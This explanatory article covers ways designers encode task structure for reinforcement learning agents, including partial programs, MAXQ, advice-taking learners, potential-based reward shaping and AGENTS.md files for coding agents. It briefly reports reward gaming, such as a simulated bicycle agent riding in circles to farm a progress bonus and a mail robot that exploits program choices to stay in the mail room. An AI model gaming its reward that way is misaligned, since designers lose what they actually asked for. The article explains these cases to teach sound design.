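# Task structure written by designers for learning agents, from partial programs to reward machines and language-model plans

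## What can a designer tell a learning agent about its task?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent is a program that acts in a game, a simulation or the physical world. In the simplest setting, it starts with only a list of possible actions. The designer who sets the task usually knows far more, including what the parts of the task are, which of them must come first, and what the agent should never do. Task structure is whatever the designer states about how the task breaks into parts, their order, and what the agent may do.

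Designers have several reasons to write down a task's structure. A learner that starts with the parts may need less practice, people may find its behaviour easier to follow, and a written limit may hold where a learned habit would not. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that structure from a human expert can improve exploration, learning and generalisation, but that a decomposition that fits the problem badly can slow learning or leave the agent with worse behaviour. An agent can also try to discover the structure for itself, which is a large research field. Klissarov and colleagues warn, however, that discovery can take more experience and computation than solving the task without a hierarchy.

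### A bridge on a small grid

One small task is enough to compare the forms a designer's knowledge can take. It comes from *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017), which introduced a crafting world on a two-dimensional grid, inspired by Minecraft. The map contains scattered wood, iron and grass, as well as crafting stations such as a workbench and a factory. The agent walks around and can perform a "use" action on an object it is facing. This action adds a raw material to the agent's inventory or, at a station, turns what the agent carries into something new.

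Andreas and colleagues defined ten tasks in this world. One of them, "make bridge", consists of getting iron, getting wood and using the factory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) reuses the ten tasks but removes every ordering that the world does not require, so the agent may get the iron and the wood in either order, though it still needs both before the factory is useful. The reward is 1 for finishing the bridge and 0 for every step before that.

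The tasks share parts. "Get wood" is a step in eight of the ten, and building the bridge is also a step in getting the gold, because the agent has to cross water to reach it.

### Learning from reward alone

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor (explained below) and a transition rule, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

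$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \Pr(S_{t+1} = s' \mid S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

"Markov" means that the formula includes nothing earlier than the present state. A state of the bridge task must therefore include the inventory as well as the map. An agent beside the factory with wood and iron is in a different state from one there with nothing.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. Mathematically it is a probability for every action in every state:

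$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s)$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each one shrunk according to how long it takes to arrive:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Both groups set it to 0.9 in their crafting experiments. At that value, finishing a bridge on the twentieth action gives a return, measured from the start, of $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14, while finishing it on the fortieth gives about 0.016. The reward is 1 in both cases, but the quicker route's return is more than eight times as large.

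To compare actions the agent needs a forecast for each of them. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking it now and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy would only have to pick the largest one in each state. It does not have them, so it estimates them from experience. The method that Klissarov and colleagues think probably the most used for this is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate $Q$ and corrects it after every action:

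$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)\,]$$

The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate. It equals the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this error each update corrects.

In the bridge task, suppose that all estimates start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The agent stands at the factory with wood and iron, uses the factory, and receives a reward of 1. The task is then over, so there is no next action to count, and the estimate for that last step rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time the agent moves to the factory from one step away, carrying wood and iron, the estimate for that move becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5$, or 0.225. Over many attempts, value spreads backwards from the reward one step at a time. With a table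 of estimates, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent never stops trying every action in every state. For worlds too big for a table, a neural network can supply the estimates instead, but convergence is then no longer guaranteed.

Before the first bridge, however, every correction in this example is zero. The agent can walk for hours and its table will look as it did at the start. *Sparse reward* is the usual name for the problem: a reward that arrives, as *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) puts it, only after a large sequence of specific actions. In the bridge task the reward function is as sparse as it could be:

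$$r(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the step completes the bridge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Agents commonly explore with a method called $\varepsilon$-greedy, taking a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. When all the estimates are equal, the agent effectively wanders. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) works through the simplest case, a chain of states with the actions "left" and "right" and a reward only at the far end. The number of attempts before the first reward grows exponentially with the length of the chain. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a 1991 result for the same exponential growth with the size of the environment.

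An open grid is easier to explore than such a chain, because the agent can retrace a wrong step, and a random walker with enough time will reach a tree. In the bridge task, though, reaching a tree teaches the agent nothing. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain why crude exploration often works well in practice despite its terrible worst case. Part of its answer is that the learner doesn't have to find the best policy at once, only a better policy close to its present one. The bridge task has no such intermediate policy, because one that fetches wood every time and then stops earns the same as one that walks into a wall.

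Andreas and colleagues report that on this grid, an agent that starts at random essentially never discovers the reward in their longest tasks, which have four or five parts. The bridge task is somewhat easier because it has three parts, but Toro Icarte and colleagues still call Q-learning on its own "hopeless" in this world.

### Subtasks and options

A person who hears the rules of the crafting world thinks in subtasks rather than single steps: first "get wood", then "get iron", then "use the factory". A subtask is a named part of the task with its own end condition.

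Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the idea the mathematical form that much later work adopted. An option is a policy for a subtask together with a rule for where it may start and when it stops, and they write it as a triple:

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which the option may begin, $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends on reaching state $s$. Their example is opening a door. The option may begin wherever there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it ends once the door is open. For "get wood", $\mathcal{I}$ could be every state with wood left on the map, $\pi$ could be a route to the nearest tree followed by "use", and $\beta$ would be 1 once wood is in the inventory and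 0 before that.

A single action is also an option, one that lasts a single step. An agent can therefore choose between "step left" and "get wood" in the same way, and Q-learning needs little change. The agent adds up the discounted rewards it collects while the option runs, and if the option lasted $k$ steps, it multiplies the value of what follows by $\gamma^k$ instead of $\gamma$. Options reduce the number of decisions the agent has to make. With working options for the three subtasks, building the bridge takes three choices, and two of the 27 possible sequences succeed, so even an agent choosing options at random would soon find the reward.

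Either somebody has to supply the options or the agent has to learn them. A designer can write the whole option by hand, including where it starts, where it ends and the policy in between. In Sutton and colleagues' example of a robot docking with its battery charger, the hand-made policy covers only the states in which the charger is in sight. Or the designer can fix where a subtask starts and ends and let the agent learn the policy. Hand-made options can also fail. Klissarov and colleagues imagine an agent with a door-opening skill facing a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. If the agent must use the ready-made skill, it cannot get through, but it might if it still controls its individual movements.

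### Where the knowledge can go

Options provide a vocabulary, but they don't specify where in the system to put the designer's knowledge about the bridge. Researchers have tried several places.

A designer can guide the agent most directly by specifying its policy. In a partial program, the designer writes the agent's program but leaves some decisions open, for instance "fetch wood and iron, in whichever order the learner prefers, then go to the factory". A policy sketch gives much less detail. It is only a list, such as "get iron, get wood, use factory", with no definition of the terms. The designer can also write the whole policy as a short program, including the walking, which leaves little or nothing to learn. Workflows for language-model agents also belong in this family, because a developer fixes the steps and the model carries out each one.

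A designer can also put knowledge about the task into the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that someone has to program the reward function anyway. Ordinarily the agent sees only the function's numerical output, but their reward machine also shows it the stages of the task that the reward depends on. For the bridge, these stages would be "nothing yet", "wood", "iron", "both" and "done".

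The designer can also put task structure in a third place, the knowledge base of a planner, which is a program that works out a course of action in advance from a description of what each action does. In a hierarchical task network, the designer writes methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones, and the planner applies them until only executable actions remain. Finally, the designer can give the learner advice, such as "if you have wood and iron, go to the factory". Advice biases the learner's early choices, but later experience can outweigh it.

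These forms differ in how strictly they constrain the agent. A partial program is binding, because the learner can make only the decisions the program leaves open, whereas advice can be overridden. The difference matters most when the designer is wrong or too specific. Suppose the bridge task is laid out on a line, with the agent at position 0, wood at 2, iron at 10 and the factory at 12. Fetching the wood first takes 12 steps, while fetching the iron first takes 28, because the agent has to go back for the wood before walking to the factory. If a binding instruction says to get the iron first, the agent will always take the longer route, however much it practises. A learner given the same instruction as advice could learn to ignore it. But a designer might want some instructions, such as "never step in the water", to be binding.

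Reward machines don't fit either description neatly. They leave all of the agent's actions available but define what counts as success. If the designer's stages put iron before wood, an agent that collects wood first gets no credit for that wood.

Forms of task structure also differ in whether their terms refer to anything the system can observe. A reward machine moves from one stage to the next when certain named events happen. A labelling function, which is code or a model, reports which of these events have just happened. In the bridge task, it would report "got wood" at the step where wood enters the inventory. Terms linked to observations in this way are called grounded. On a grid, the labelling function takes a few lines of code, but for a robot with a camera, recognising that it now holds a piece of wood may be a hard problem in itself.

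The terms in a policy sketch are bare names. Andreas and colleagues give the learner no information on what "get wood" means, neither what it looks like nor any reward for doing it, and the sketch would work just as well with "b1" in its place. All that the learner can use is the order of the names and the fact that the same name turns up in other tasks. That makes sketches cheap to write, since nobody has to build a detector. It also means that a sketch for one task alone contains very little information. (A language model is a special case here, because it has met the word "wood" in its training text and can act on a name that would be empty to a fresh network.)

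| Form | Where it sits | The bridge task in this form | Hold on the agent | What its terms refer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial program | Policy | Fetch wood and iron, order left open; then use the factory | Binds, except at the open decisions | Conditions that the program can test |
| Policy sketch | Policy | get iron, get wood, use factory | Binds, including the order | Nothing: bare names |
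| Full program | Policy | Every test and every move | Binds throughout | Conditions that the program can test |
| Reward machine | Reward | Five stages, with a reward of 1 on reaching "done" | Binds the goal, leaves actions free | Events from a labelling function |
| Task network | Planner's knowledge base | Method: get wood and get iron in any order, then use the factory | Binds the planner | Facts in the planner's model of the world |
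| Advice | Alongside the learner | With wood and iron in hand, head for the factory | Suggests | Conditions that the agent can observe |

The entries describe usual practice, and designers can mix them. For example, a designer could attach detectors to the names in a sketch, or give a learner a full program as a starting point that it may later abandon. The fixed order of a sketch is harder to avoid. A sketch is a single sequence, so a designer who wants to say "wood and iron, in either order" has to pick one order or choose another form.

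## How do partial programs divide the work between programmer and learner?

A choice point is a place where a partial program lists several options without choosing one. When the agent reaches one, the learner picks an option, and the code runs until the next choice point. A full set of these decisions is called a completion of the program, and the learner's job is to find the best completion.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell (1997) trace partial descriptions of behaviour back to Hsu's partial programs, which worked with a logical planner. Their own agent instead fills the gaps in the description by trial and error.

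### Machines with open choices

Their programs are finite-state machines, and one machine can call another as a subroutine, so they named the approach hierarchies of abstract machines (HAMs). A machine has four kinds of state:

- An action state carries out an action in the environment.
- A call state starts another machine.
- A choice state lists several possible next states and leaves the selection to the learner.
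- A stop state ends the machine and returns control to the machine that called it.

After an action or a call, the next machine state depends on what the agent observes. A very small machine might amount to "repeatedly choose right or down", which rules out every policy that ever goes up or left. A HAM can also leave every choice to the learner, or fix every move.

Parr and Russell's main example is a robot in a maze of hallways with obstacles. When the robot meets an obstacle, one of their machines offers a choice between following the wall and backing off to try another route. Wall-following fails at obstacles that curve inwards. Backing off always works in this maze but can waste time. The programmer knows both manoeuvres but doesn't need to know which suits which obstacle.

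### Why only the choice points need values

An agent running a HAM has both a world state $s$ and a program state $m$, which includes which machine called which. Parr and Russell treat each pair $[s, m]$ as one state of a combined decision problem. When $m$ is an action state, the agent has only one available action. When $m$ is a choice state, its available actions are the options in the program. Taking one of these options changes $m$ but does not change $s$, and it earns no reward.

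They prove that this combination is again a Markov decision process, and that its best policy is the best one the program permits for the original task. They then keep only the choice states, since the agent has nothing to decide in the other pairs. The result is a semi-Markov decision process, in which one decision may last several time steps, as with options.

The learning rule, HAMQ-learning, is Q-learning with a running total. After each choice the agent sets $r_c$ to 0 and $\beta_c$ to 1, and at every time step that earns a reward $r$ it updates both, in this order:

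$$r_c \leftarrow r_c + \beta_c\, r, \qquad \beta_c \leftarrow \gamma\, \beta_c$$

On arriving at the next choice point $[s', m']$, it corrects its estimate for the option $a$ that it took at the previous one, $[s_c, m_c]$:

$$Q([s_c, m_c], a) \leftarrow Q([s_c, m_c], a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_c + \beta_c \max_{a'} Q([s', m'], a') - Q([s_c, m_c], a)\,\big]$$

For any HAM and any world with finitely many states, the estimates lead with probability 1 to the best option at every choice point, provided the agent explores suitably and the learning rate shrinks at the right pace. The resulting policy is hierarchically optimal, meaning that it is the best policy the program permits, but it may be worse than the best policy overall.

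### The bridge in ten lines

Here is the bridge task as a partial program. The word `choose` marks a choice point, and `act` carries out an action.

```
 1  def make_bridge():
 2      while missing("wood", "iron"):
 3          item = choose(missing("wood", "iron"))      # A: which material next
 4          go_to(choose(squares_with(item)))           # B: which tree or deposit
 5          act("use")
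 6      go_to(factory)
 7      act("use")
 8  def go_to(target):
 9      while not facing(target):
10          act(choose("up", "down", "left", "right"))  # C: which step
```

The learner has to work out the order of the materials, which tree and which iron deposit to visit, and how to walk. The programmer has already decided the following:

- The agent collects wood and iron, and never grass.
- It performs "use" only in front of the thing it set out for.
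- It goes to the factory once it has both materials, and not before.
- It never tries the workbench.
- Once it has picked a target, it keeps walking until it gets there.

These decisions remove most of the sparse-reward problem. An agent that chooses at random will still walk badly, but it will have built a bridge whenever this program finishes.

The reward also affects the estimates for earlier choices sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ again, suppose all estimates start at zero. The last choice before the first bridge is a step that leaves the agent facing the factory. The program then performs "use" with no further choice, so the reward of 1 arrives one time step later and is discounted to $r_c = 0.9$. The estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.45 on the first success. In the earlier example of plain Q-learning, the estimate for the same step stayed at 0 on the first success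 and rose to 0.225 on the next visit.

### How much the maze program saved

The maze in Parr and Russell's experiment has about 3,600 states. Each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise sends the robot sideways. Their HAM has three levels. The top level chooses a direction at each intersection, the middle level chooses among four ways of dealing with obstacles, and the bottom level turns these into single moves.

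They first tested planning, where the computer knows the maze's transition probabilities. Solving the original problem took 4,544 seconds. Solving the reduced one took 185 seconds, plus 866 seconds to construct it with code they describe as poorly optimised. The gap was wider for learning. Plain Q-learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach a level that HAMQ-learning reached in 270,000, about 33 times as many. Even after 20,000,000 iterations, plain Q-learning had not caught up.

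The speedup was measured in only one maze, and the programmers knew that it consisted of hallways and intersections. Parr and Russell say that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put in. They also note that standard techniques such as eligibility traces, which pass credit back over many steps, would have improved the Q-learning results, though these techniques also work with HAMs.

### From machines to Lisp

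Writing HAMs by hand soon becomes tedious because a finite-state machine has no variables. The bridge program uses one routine, `go_to(target)`, for every tree, every deposit and the factory, but the 1997 language would need a separate machine for each. *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2000) added parameters, memory variables, interrupts and aborts. An interrupt suspends a routine to deal with something else and then resumes it, while an abort ends the routine. If the chosen tree disappears while the agent is on its way, an abort on line 4 of the bridge program could stop the agent from walking forever.

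The test world is an office building where a robot delivers mail and patrols, and has to keep its battery charged and its camera lens clean. The older language requires a check for a dirty lens after every state of every machine, but in the new language the programmer writes the check once, as an interrupt. The new program needs 9 machines, while an equivalent program in the older language needs 63.

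The world has 38,400 states, and a plain Q-learner must estimate 307,200 values, eight per state. With the partial program, the learner has 7,816 choice points and must estimate 15,800 values, about two per choice point. The new language features save the programmer's time but don't contribute to this reduction. Andre and Russell point out that equivalent programs in the two languages reduce the problem by the same amount and speed up learning equally.

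They went on to build the open choices into Lisp, a general programming language, and called the result ALisp. In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) then addressed a weakness of the HAMQ-learner, which stores separate values for every combination of world state and program state. For example, it learns how to walk to a particular tree once for an agent carrying iron and again for an agent carrying nothing. State abstraction lets the learner ignore whatever is irrelevant to the current decision, and they showed how to do this without giving up hierarchical optimality.

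### MAXQ and the cost of ignoring context

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, asks the programmer for something different. The programmer draws a graph of subtasks and states, for each one, when it ends and which smaller subtasks or actions it may use, but not in what order to use them. The learner works out a policy for every subtask. It also splits each value in two:

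$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)$$

$V(a, s)$ is the reward expected while the agent carries out $a$, and $C(i, s, a)$ is the reward expected afterwards, until the parent subtask $i$ is complete. Dietterich's example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that must pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares and drive them to another. Every action has a reward of $-1$, and a delivery adds 20. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the destination is seven moves beyond that. The value of the situation is then $-1$ for the move, 0 for completing the drive to the passenger (since the taxi has arrived), $-1$ for the pickup, and 12 for the delivery (20 minus 8 for the seven moves and the drop-off), for a total of 10.

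Because the pieces are separate, each can ignore different things. For example, the piece that drives to the passenger can ignore the passenger's destination. This is called state abstraction, and Dietterich found that MAXQ depends on it. In a harder version of the taxi problem, where moves sometimes go astray and passengers sometimes change their destination, MAXQ without state abstraction took longer to converge than plain Q-learning. With state abstraction, MAXQ took about 40,000 steps to reach the best policy that the hierarchy allows, roughly half as many as plain Q-learning needed to perform as well.

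MAXQ gives a weaker guarantee than HAMQ-learning. It converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask's own objective, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A subtask's policy need not account for what happens after the subtask ends, even within its parent task. This independence from context lets the agent learn a subtask once and reuse it anywhere.

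In the basic taxi problem, the recursively optimal, hierarchically optimal and overall best policies are the same, according to *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008). A difference appears once the taxi can choose its passengers. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2006) tested a version with 15,552 states and two passengers at a time, some more generous than others. The recursively optimal learner was too willing to serve generous passengers bound for remote squares, because it counted the fare but not the disadvantage of starting the next job from there. Even so, its policy was only slightly worse.

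The difference can be much larger when the vehicle needs fuel. Schultink and colleagues describe a small two-room world where the vehicle can refuel only in the first room and receives a heavy penalty for moving on an empty tank. A learner whose subtask is just "leave the first room" takes the lower door without refuelling and ends with a total reward of $-50$. The hierarchically optimal policy refuels, leaves by the upper door and ends with a total reward of 3. But when Schultink and colleagues added fuel to the full taxi problem, which then has 5,500 states, the two kinds of policy hardly differed.

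The same thing can happen with the bridge. Suppose the agent stands at position 0 on a line with iron in hand, the factory is at 12, and there are trees at $-3$ and 4. If "get wood" ends as soon as the agent has wood, the recursively optimal policy walks to the nearer tree, at $-3$, and needs 18 steps in total. The tree at 4 is on the way to the factory, so a policy that goes there needs only 12.

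ALisp's learner avoids this mistake by adding a third term to the value, for the reward expected after the current subroutine ends. That term can depend on almost every variable in the world, which makes it slow to learn. Marthi and colleagues replace it with an estimate of the state each subroutine is likely to end in, and use the calling routine's value for that state. In MAXQ, the programmer can correct the same mistake by hand with an extra reward for ending a subtask in a good state, but has to guess how good each end state is.

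### Skipping transitions that need no learning

At the start of the bridge program, the agent chooses a material at A, a tree at B and a first step at C, all before anything in the world has changed. Bai and Russell (2017), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions*, call the move from one such choice to the next an internal transition. It always earns zero reward, and its outcome is certain. If option $c$ takes the program from $m$ to $m'$ without an action, then:

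$$Q([s, m], c) = \max_{c'} Q([s, m'], c')$$

The value of "wood" at A therefore equals the value of the best tree at B, which equals the value of the best first step at C. Only the last value has to be learned from experience. The HAMQ-INT algorithm detects internal transitions as the program runs, records them and calculates the earlier values from the later ones.

In the taxi problem, averaged over 400 runs, HAMQ-INT learned markedly faster than HAMQ-learning, which beat MAXQ early in training. The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Bai and Russell added a choice to their taxi program, whether to repeat a move once or twice, partly to create more internal transitions. Their program also fixes the order "drive there, then pick up", which MAXQ has to learn.

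The harder test was Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. Positions and speeds vary continuously, and each player acts every 100 milliseconds. In the rival method, a player who could kick the ball learned when to hold it and when to pass. Players who couldn't kick it followed fixed rules. The one who could reach the ball soonest went for it, and the others ran a hand-written routine for moving into open space. The partial programs had no such routine, so their players had to learn where to run. HAMQ-learning overtook a version of the rival in which the players shared what they learned, but only after about 15 hours of training. HAMQ-INT performed best. To Bai and Russell's knowledge, this was the first use of HAMs in a very complex domain, twenty years after the original paper.

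### When the program is wrong

All these methods rely on a programmer who can see in advance how the task breaks up, and even simple breakdowns can contain hidden mistakes. Dietterich describes a robot that must cross from a left-hand room to a goal in a right-hand room. It seems natural to end each room's subtask when the robot leaves that room or reaches the goal. But if both endings count as success, the robot in the right-hand room usually heads for the nearest door instead of the goal. It returns to the left-hand room, completes that room's subtask by leaving again, and repeats the loop forever. Dietterich reports that such mistakes were easy to make.

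Andre and Russell assumed that their mail robot should patrol four locations whenever it had no mail to deliver. To their surprise, late deliveries reduced the reward so much that the best behaviour was to wait in the mail room. The learner found a way to do this within the program, by using the choices inside the navigation routine to stay in the mail room instead of travelling to the location it had been given. When Andre and Russell changed the program so that the navigation routine had to take the robot somewhere, the robot patrolled as they had intended but received less reward.

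A loose program may permit behaviour its author didn't intend, and a tight one may exclude the best behaviour. More training doesn't fix that exclusion, because the convergence proof covers only the policies the program permits. Plain Q-learning isn't limited in this way. In Dietterich's taxi experiment, it took twice as long to match the best hierarchical policy but then surpassed it. The hierarchical taxi was slow to respond when a passenger changed destination, because it had to finish the drive it had already started.

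One remedy is to learn with the hierarchy and then relax it. Dietterich's agent gradually stops running subtasks to the end and instead chooses again from the top of the graph after every action. This made its performance optimal in the taxi problem and improved it in a second maze task, though not to the optimum. A HAM can't be relaxed this way because HAMQ-learning doesn't store separate values for the subtasks. Another remedy is to let the agent choose single actions as well as the ready-made routines. The best policy is then always available, but Dietterich warns that the routines may no longer speed up learning and can even slow it down.

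Dietterich expected the programmer's part to shrink. He compared hierarchies with belief networks, which represent probabilities. Experts at first drew the structure of these networks by hand, and later methods learned it from data. *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2018) attempts this for HAMs by building the machines from clusters of similar states.

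## Can a learner take advice and still overrule it?

A learner can disregard advice, unlike a partial program. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by telling it about its surroundings and what they wanted from it. It would work out what to do from these statements by logical deduction, without trial and error.

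### Advice inside the network

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes RATLE, a system that combines advice with trial and error. A neural network estimates the agent's Q-values, with one output for each action. A person watching the agent can give advice at any time in a simple programming language with if-then rules, loops and sequences of actions. In the bridge task, that person might write "if you have wood and iron and the factory is to the east, move east".

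RATLE builds the rule into the network itself, roughly as follows (the numbers are only for illustration):

1. It adds a unit for the rule and connects it to the inputs for the three conditions. If each connection has a weight of 4 and the unit's threshold is 10, the unit switches on when all three conditions hold, since they add up to 12, and stays off when only two do.
2. It connects this unit to the output for "move east" with a positive weight, say 0.5. Whenever the rule applies, the estimate for moving east is now 0.5 higher, so the agent is more likely to go that way.
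3. Q-learning continues as before. The error in each estimate changes the weights that produced it, including the new ones.

A sequence of actions also needs units that remember how far the agent has got.

Suppose a lake lies between the agent and the factory. Moving east then earns less than the raised estimate, so the errors are negative and the weight of 0.5 shrinks. The weight may fall to zero, or the network may learn an exception for squares next to water. If the advice is useful, its weight can stay the same or grow.

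Maclin and Shavlik's learner earned significantly more reward with good advice. The advice helped at whatever stage of training they gave it, and more advice later could bring further gains. Their method also beat a naive way of using the same kind of advice. Bad advice enters the network in the same way, and the agent generally has to act on it and do badly before learning from the errors can weaken it. Bad advice may therefore reduce reward for a while even if the learner can overrule it.

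### A price for ignoring advice

In a network like this, advice and experience end up mixed in the same weights. A later method, knowledge-based kernel regression, keeps them separate by fitting a function to the agent's experience and treating advice as an extra condition the function should meet. *Knowledge Based Support Vector Regression for Reinforcement Learning* (Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, 2005) applied the method to Keepaway, a simulated football exercise.

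The method at first required advice about Q-values. For example, a rule might require the value of shooting to be at least 1 when the goal is no more than 15 metres away and the goalie leaves an angle of at least 25 degrees. Someone who knows football but not reinforcement learning would struggle to choose that number. In a second paper, Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, let the adviser say instead that shooting is better than passing in those situations. In mathematical form, the advice is:

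$$Bx \le d \;\Rightarrow\; Q_p(x) - Q_n(x) \ge \beta$$

Here $x$ is a list of measurements of the situation, such as distances and angles, and $Bx \le d$ picks out the situations where the advice applies. In those situations, the preferred action $p$ should be worth at least $\beta$ more than the other action $n$.

In their experiments, the Q-value of each action $a$ is a weighted sum of features, $w_a \cdot x + b_a$. The learner chooses the weights that minimise:

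$$\sum_a \big(\lVert w_a \rVert_1 + \nu |b_a| + C \lVert s_a \rVert_1\big) + \sum_i \big(\mu_1 \lVert z_i \rVert_1 + \mu_2 \zeta_i\big)$$

The first two terms keep the weights small. The term with $s_a$ penalises errors on past experience, and the terms with $z_i$ and $\zeta_i$ penalise departures from advice $i$. The advice is a soft constraint, which the learner may violate but incurs a penalty for doing so. If, in the learner's experience, passes have scored more often than shots in the situations where the adviser preferred shooting, the learner can accept the penalty and pass.

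Maclin and colleagues tested the method on BreakAway, in which two attackers try to score against a goalie within ten seconds. The attacker with the ball can shoot, pass or move in one of four directions. A goal earns a reward of 2, a missed shot 0, and losing the ball or running out of time $-1$. Attackers who choose actions at random score in fewer than 3% of games. The advice was to shoot in the situations described above, and to pass when more than 15 metres from the goal if the teammate is closer to the goal and at least 3 metres from the goalie. Attackers with this advice earned significantly more reward after 25,000 games than those without advice, averaged over ten runs. They also did better than attackers with similar advice about Q-values.

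After $g$ games, the penalties for departing from the advice had shrunk to $e^{-g/2500}$ of their original size. By game 25,000 that was about 1/22,000, so the attackers could ignore the advice with almost no penalty. The learner also refitted its weights from scratch every 100 games. The advantage at the end therefore probably came from the experience the attackers had gathered while the advice still influenced them. The experiment included no deliberately bad advice, so it doesn't show how fast the attackers would have recovered from it.

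### Rewards for progress

A designer can also give advice through the reward, by adding a small bonus for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a bonus for moving toward the goal. The agent learned to ride in circles because it received the bonus again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures in reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. In their method, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher for states that seem closer to success. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward:

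$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel because the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. If the potential is 0 once the task is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent starts. The extra reward therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

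For the bridge, the designer might set the potential to 0 with no materials, 0.3 with one, 0.6 with both and 0 after the bridge is finished. With $\gamma = 0.9$, picking up the first material gives a reward of $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0 = 0.27$, and picking up the second gives $0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.24$. The agent therefore gets a reward to learn from at the first tree, long before it finishes its first bridge. Each step of walking with one material gives a reward of $-0.03$, and finishing the bridge gives $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$.

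Suppose the agent could also drop wood and pick it up again. With a plain bonus of 0.3 for every pickup, it could repeat this forever, collecting the bonus every second step. Its return would be $0.3 / (1 - 0.9^2)$, or about 1.58, which is more than it could earn by building the bridge. With the potential, picking up the wood adds 0.27, and dropping it one step later subtracts 0.3, which is also 0.27 after discounting, so the loop earns nothing.

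*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse. Any other change to the reward, except rescaling all of it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the problem. The paper gives methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. A designer can also compute potentials from an automaton that tracks the stages of the task.

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the agent finds it. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potential, and which gets no shaping rewards, makes the same updates as one that starts without the potential and receives them. The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. In the earlier example with the wood at 2 and the iron at 10, a potential that favours getting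 the iron first might send the agent past the wood for many attempts, but with enough exploration it could still learn the 12-step route.

### Instruction files for coding agents

All of these methods need advice in a formal notation or as numbers. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2011) instead built a program that learned to use the manual of the strategy game Civilization II while it played. Language models can take advice in ordinary language from the start, and developers now write a lot of it for coding agents. A coding agent is a language model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

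The advice usually goes in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the project's repository. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as a long-term memory for the agent. They record things like the project's architecture, test commands and coding conventions, so developers don't have to explain them in every session. A short one, for a Python bioinformatics library, has 21 lines.

Unlike RATLE, these agents don't update their model's weights while they work, so a failure doesn't weaken the instruction that caused it. An agent may disregard a bad line in one session, but the line will still be there in the next unless someone edits the file.

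Early tests gave conflicting results on whether the files save effort. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that with a file, median task time fell from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds and the median amount of text the model produced fell by about 17%. Neither figure shows whether the code was correct.

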